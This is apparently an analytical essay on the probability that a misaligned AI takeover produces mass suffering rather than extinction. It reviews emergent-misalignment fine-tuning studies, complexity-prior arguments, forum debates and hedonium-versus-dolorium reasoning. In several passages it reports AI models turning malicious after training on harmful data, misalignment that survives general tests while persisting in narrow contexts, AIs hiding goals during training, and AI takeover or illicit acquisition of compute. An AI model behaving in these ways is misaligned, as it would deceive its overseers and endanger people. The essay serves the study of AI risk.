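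Other researchers doubt that the models take on an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. Answers were less malicious when the questions were less similar to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Presenting the same training content as advice also produced about twice as much misalignment as presenting it as code.

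Li and colleagues also found that training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice caused very similar changes inside the models, but the changes from medical advice had almost nothing in common with those from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code change from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

### From hostile answers to a lasting goal

A final goal would guide an AI's behaviour across many situations, but the malice in these models is inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version 350 questions, keeping the worst of ten answers to each. Between 65% and 97% of the kept answers were harmful, but the rate was lower for every version when they took only one answer per question.

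Weckauff and colleagues also gave each of the six versions descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned AI every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. A model with a consistent goal might still describe itself wrongly, but these results don't look like those of a single malicious character with a settled aim.

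An AI with a lasting goal should also try to keep it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally work to preserve what they value. But Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from their insecure-code model with only about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed, and that small details such as the length of the answers had a large effect.

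Apparent cures can be misleading, though. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which, after further harmless training, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it remained on questions that resembled the original data. A developer who relied on general tests would think the problem had gone away. The model may have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts, without hiding anything on purpose.

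The tests also provide little evidence about suffering. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 sets of harmful training data, and split misalignment into eight behaviours, including deception, abuse and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. None of the eight behaviours involves aiming to keep anyone in pain. A model that calls for human eradication is describing extinction, and one that gives dangerous medical advice may have no aim for humanity.

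These experiments make some kinds of value-driven suffering more plausible, but they don't show how likely they are. An AI trained on human writing has already learned what cruel characters are like, so it doesn't have to arrive at cruelty by chance, and developers can bring out such characters unintentionally. For a takeover to end in torment, the malice would also have to survive later training and the AI's own reflection, shape its long-term plans, and lead it to keep victims alive rather than kill them. Researchers could already test part of this by giving a malicious model control of a simulated population and checking whether it would sacrifice another of its goals in order to keep people suffering.

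## Can the odds be derived from the range of goals an AI might have?

Counting the goals an AI could have doesn't give a usable probability of suffering, because the answer depends mostly on what one counts and how one describes it. Some have used such counts to argue that suffering is almost impossible, since hardly any possible goals involve people. Others have used them to argue that it is likely, since so many things have to go right for the future to be good.

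### A tiny share of all possible goals

An AI could in principle aim at almost anything, such as making paperclips, computing digits of pi or keeping its camera image white. Goals that involve living humans make up a tiny share of these, and goals that require humans to suffer make up an even smaller share. A LessWrong post about the danger to people alive today gives this as one reason to expect extinction rather than torment. The post also warns against assuming a roughly 50% chance that an AI's goal involves humans just because it either does or doesn't. The same reasoning would give a 50% chance that the goal involves giraffes.

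There are infinitely many possible goals, so they can't all have the same probability. Assigning probabilities therefore requires a rule for favouring some goals over others, and a common rule favours simpler ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A complexity prior gives it a probability of roughly 2^−K before any evidence, so each extra bit halves the probability.

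The post supposes that a future with simulated sentient minds takes more than 200 bits to specify, and its author thinks even 200 is too low. The starting probability would then be below 2^−200, or about 6 in 10^61. The author compares this with Bostrom's estimate that the far future could contain 10^58 centuries of simulated human life, which is 10^60 years. The probability might be low enough to make the expected suffering small even at that scale, but the result is extremely sensitive to the number of bits.

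| Length of the description | Starting probability | Expected suffering, if all 10^60 years would be miserable |
|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | 7 in 10^46 | 700 trillion years |
| 200 bits | 6 in 10^61 | About seven months |
| 250 bits | 6 in 10^76 | Less than a ten-millionth of a second |

Fifty bits is about six characters of computer text. Nobody can estimate the length of the shortest description of such a future to within six characters, or even six thousand.

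A tiny starting probability also means little by itself, because every specific goal has one. If a goal of tormenting people took 200 bits to specify, its starting probability would be about 6 in 10^61. But if a paperclip goal took 190 bits, torment would start out about a thousandth as likely as paperclips.

Developers don't draw goals at random, either. A program that writes fluent English takes far more than 200 bits to specify, yet developers routinely build such programs because training selects for them. When OpenAI's labellers picked the best of four continuations for GPT-2, each choice carried up to two bits of information, so a hundred choices could in principle offset a 200-bit penalty. Training may not push AIs towards cruelty, but if it does, the complexity prior offers almost no protection.

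Bostrom argued in 2014 that a programmer in a hurry would give an AI a simple, meaningless goal because it is easier to code. The post's author doubts that this still holds. Developers train language models on human writing and human tasks, and when current systems fail, they usually pursue something related to what their developers rewarded. One reader objected to treating all goals alike, arguing that people will try to give AIs goals that involve people. The post's author replied that a failed attempt might still leave no conscious humans, only "molecular smiley faces", tiny patterns that technically satisfy the goal.

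In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an AI safety researcher compared alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is a future that people want, some other parts of the board are futures full of suffering, and missing the board gives an empty universe. For one kind of AI, the researcher expected obvious training methods to hit the board but not the bullseye. The researcher accepted that another kind, which behaves well in training while hiding a different goal, could have a goal as arbitrary as having an all-white field of view.

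Counting goals is even less informative about suffering that an AI causes as a means to another goal. The post suggests that simulations run for some other purpose would also start with a very low probability, which good arguments could raise only slightly. But a complexity prior penalises long programs, and a short program can have complicated results. The laws of physics are fairly short, and they produced animals that feel pain. If a simple goal such as making paperclips would lead an AI to run such simulations, the goal needs no extra bits to specify them.

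### Many things have to go right

David Althaus argued for high odds in the 2017 LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk. He wrote that a very good future must eliminate pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death all at once, whereas sadistic programmers, a totalitarian regime or a failure in just one part of AI safety could each produce a terrible one. He added that even a writer with little imagination can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail. He concluded that an AI with unrelated goals is more likely to create suffering by accident than to create anything people value.

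Sotala and Gloor make a similar point with the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Biologists have applied it to animals, where a single unsuitable trait can prevent domestication. Sotala and Gloor also cite psychological research suggesting that bad events affect people more than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

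These are good reasons to think a very good future is hard to achieve, but falling short of one doesn't have to involve much suffering. If ten independent things must go right and each has a 90% chance, they all go right 35% of the time. The other 65% of outcomes include empty universes, dull ones and pleasant ones that could have been better. MacAskill thinks humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80%, and that a surviving civilisation should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He therefore accepts a version of Althaus's premise, but he doesn't conclude that the future will be full of suffering.

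Althaus was also comparing suffering with happiness, whereas the usual question about a takeover is how likely suffering is compared with extinction. Extinction has many separate causes too, including industrial expansion, war between AIs and deliberate killing. An essay that Althaus quoted argues that more arrangements of matter contain strong suffering than contain anything people would value. Even if so, most arrangements contain no minds, so counting arrangements makes an empty universe the most likely result.

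### The peak and the pit

In the same discussion, cousin_it described a landscape in which each point is a possible AI and its height is the value of the future that AI would create. Most of the landscape is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, narrow peak represents AIs that share human values. The peak is surrounded by a pit, far deeper than the peak is high, of AIs that come close to human values but get something important wrong. If an AI from the pit were more likely than one from the peak, cousin_it would prefer extinction by an AI from the plain.

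The probability of mass suffering depends more on how wide a range of goals would lead to it than on how bad the suffering would be. There are usually far more possible goals just outside a small target than inside it. Suppose an AI's values can vary in ten independent ways, and the future is good only if they fall within a certain distance of the ideal. The region within twice that distance is 2^10, or 1,024, times as large, so an AI whose values fell at random within it would miss the target 99.9% of the time. But developers aim for the ideal and correct some of their mistakes, and this geometry can't be used to estimate how close they will get.

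Not every near miss has to be painful, either. A future can lack something people care about, such as variety or freedom, without anyone being in agony. cousin_it suggested that developers might prevent the worst outcomes by working out what consciousness is and telling the AI what counts as suffering, without having to specify the rest of human values. cousin_it called this a very tall order, but if it worked, the worst near misses would be much less bad.

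### If people survive, has the AI got most things right?

In comments on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one participant predicted that, if humanity avoids extinction, the most likely result is a single ruling AI that narrowly misses alignment and causes a great deal of suffering. Another participant disagreed, using Bayes' theorem. People always survive an aligned AI, the argument went, but rarely survive a misaligned one. If they are still alive, the AI is therefore probably aligned:

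P(misaligned | survival) = P(survival | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / [P(survival | misaligned) × P(misaligned) + P(aligned)]

The table below shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. The 75% comes from Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, so the table assumes that every misaligned AI takes over. The other inputs are invented.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Chance that people survive a misaligned AI | Chance that the AI is misaligned, if people survive |
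|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 75% | 64% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% |
| 1% | 75% | 99% |

The participants disagreed about both inputs. The one who used Bayes' theorem thought failed alignment usually leaves no people alive, because the AI either maximises something like its own reward signal or ends up with a completely alien goal. The other thought that full alignment was extremely unlikely and that many possible AIs would keep people alive but deny them some important part of human value. This participant thought that missing even one or two such parts could make life bad.

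People might also survive for reasons that have little to do with human values, such as the outside compensation that Redwood Research describes. An AI that keeps people alive for compensation could have goals that are far from both the best and the worst for them, and how it treated them would depend on what the party compensating it wanted.

The calculation can reassure someone asking about the future in general, but it doesn't help with the odds after a takeover. A takeover already means the AI is misaligned, so the remaining question is how it would treat the people it spared. Another participant thought ruthless competition between AIs would soon eliminate humans unless something stopped the AIs from killing them, and that whatever stopped the AIs would also determine how people lived. This participant saw little point in reasoning further without at least a guess at what that something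 might be.

### Would optimised pleasure outweigh optimised suffering?

Carl Shulman's argument against expecting net suffering comes from his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* It compares "hedonium", resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, with "dolorium", the equivalent for pain. He saw no reason to favour either, so he expected a joule of energy to produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium.

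Even a weak bias towards benevolence could then be enough for pleasure to outweigh pain, as an invented example shows. Suppose civilisations turn 1% of their resources into hedonium and 0.1% into dolorium, and both produce a million times as much feeling per joule as ordinary life. If ordinary life produces about 1 unit of feeling in total, the hedonium produces 10,000 units of pleasure and the dolorium 1,000 units of pain. Pleasure would outweigh pain about ten to one even if every ordinary life were miserable.

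Sotala and Gloor reply that the same possibility makes astronomical suffering more likely, because someone could create optimised suffering to extort agents who want to prevent it. In the example, the dolorium contains a thousand times as much suffering as all ordinary life could. Shulman's argument can therefore lower the chance of a net suffering outcome while raising the chance of an s-risk.

Knutsson (2017) questions whether the claim about energy means anything yet. He compares it to asking whether a joule can produce more units of fear or of pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. One proposal in philosophy is to use the smallest noticeable difference in feeling as the unit. But a machine that produced as many noticeable differences as possible might not suffer especially badly. Knutsson adds that, even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient to run, dolorium might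 take fewer resources to build or be easier to build.

In a 2022 reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the most pleasant state possible, so there is no pleasure greater than contentment to balance extreme pain. For someone who accepts this, no amount of hedonium could offset any dolorium. Two people could then agree on what an AI would do and still give very different probabilities of net suffering. They would find it easier to agree on the probability of astronomical suffering, because estimating it doesn't require subtracting pain from pleasure.

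### How much depends on the framework

The disputes about goals, landscapes and energy all depend on how people describe the possibilities. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that this dependence affects every precise probability estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe, including extinction from AI. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks would agree on it given the evidence. The chance that a large asteroid hits Earth is canonical, because everyone can track its orbit and their estimates converge as new measurements come in.

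Bayes' theorem shows how the same thing could fail to happen for AI:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how well one theory predicts the evidence compared with another. If a theory that predicts catastrophe and a theory that predicts a good outcome account equally well for everything that has happened so far, the ratio is 1 and people are left with their prior odds. Under a complexity prior, which gives theories with shorter descriptions higher probability, those odds depend on the language used to describe the theories. A goal of tormenting people might take a few dozen bits to describe in a language with short words for "human" and "pain", but millions in one that starts from particles. If switching languages adds 40 more bits to the description of torment than to the description of making paperclips, the odds of torment relative to paperclips fall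 by a factor of about a trillion.

This doesn't make every number equally reasonable, since the shift can't exceed what it takes to translate between the languages. But more evidence may not lead people to agree, because they can interpret the same event in opposite ways. Suppose a new AI finds many serious security flaws. This will worry someone who expects AI to escape human control, but reassure someone who expects governments to act after a warning.

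The argument is strongest for theories that make the same predictions about everything before the catastrophe, but theories about suffering often make different ones. If training produces spite, for example, today's models should punish wrongdoers more harshly than if it produces indifference. Proponents can always add exceptions to a theory to explain surprising results, but each exception makes the theory longer and therefore less probable under the same complexity rule.

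*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before the catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on how seeing it would change their estimates. That could work for takeover, but suffering has several possible causes, so forecasters would probably need a separate warning sign for each. For example, aggressive threats by AIs would help forecasters estimate the risk of suffering in conflicts, but would help little in estimating whether a lone AI would run painful simulations.

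The odds also depend on definitions that can be hard to test. A forecaster who estimates a probability by simulating many futures has to determine whether the catastrophe happened in each one. No simulation of limited length can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might recover after the simulation stops. Sotala and Gloor's pan-generational net suffering outcome is hard to confirm for the same reason, since it depends on everyone who will ever live. An astronomical suffering outcome is easier to test for, because once total suffering has passed the threshold, nothing that happens later can reverse that. The forecaster would still have to decide which simulated minds can suffer.

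### Is this Pascal's wager?

In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel rejected the comparison between fear of s-risks and Pascal's wager. A sceptic might say that if the probabilities are this uncertain, the fear rests only on how terrible s-risks would be. One of Daniel's reasons for rejecting the comparison was that Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, so he had no good reason to think his version of hell more probable than any other.

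Daniel's defence works well for probabilities of around 1%, and reasonably well for Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 for a sign error, since people routinely take precautions against dangers at those odds. It doesn't work for a calculation that multiplies 10^60 years of suffering by a probability of 6 in 10^61. Both numbers are guesses, and a small change in the length of a description is enough to turn the danger from overwhelming to trivial.

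Pascal's critics couldn't tell which god to obey, and people trying to reduce s-risks may face a similar problem. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the researcher who made the dartboard comparison expected safety research to reduce s-risks on balance. Another participant was unconvinced, because an AI that cares more about sentience might create more minds that can suffer, or give its enemies more reason to make threats. When an action could raise or lower the risk of mass suffering, each with a tiny probability, people may be unable to tell which effect is more likely.

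### Deferring to people who mostly discuss extinction

Readers who distrust all these arguments could defer to the AI safety community, which mostly discusses extinction. The LessWrong post about people alive today counts this emphasis as evidence that torment is less likely, and notes that even s-risk researchers usually focus on digital minds, animals or the distant future. But the post also gives reasons to doubt the consensus.

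The community's focus on extinction is weak evidence because it has several possible explanations. Some people avoid the subject of mass suffering because it is distressing, and others think they can do more about extinction. In the 2017 LessWrong discussion, several people said the forum had known about s-risks for years. Sotala instead recalled a conventional view that a failed AI would most likely kill everyone or, failing that, create a future that went against human values even if it made people very happy. He also recalled that an earlier scandal over one kind of s-risk had mostly led people to say they should never talk about it again.

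Researchers may not have thought much about the question. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum had found that very few people had considered whether a future in which humanity survives might be bad overall. Another, who had discussed AI risk with a few dozen researchers, replied with a guess that about 70% of them had some familiarity with the idea, but also noticed that people tend to skip over the question or leave it for later generations.

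Suppose the community would have a 90% chance of focusing on extinction if mass suffering were very unlikely, and a 60% chance if mass suffering were nearly as likely as extinction. Someone who began by thinking these two cases equally probable should then take the community's focus on extinction as a reason to raise the probability that mass suffering is very unlikely from 50% to 60%. The explicit judgments of people who have compared the two outcomes, such as Christiano and cousin_it, deserve more weight than the community's focus.
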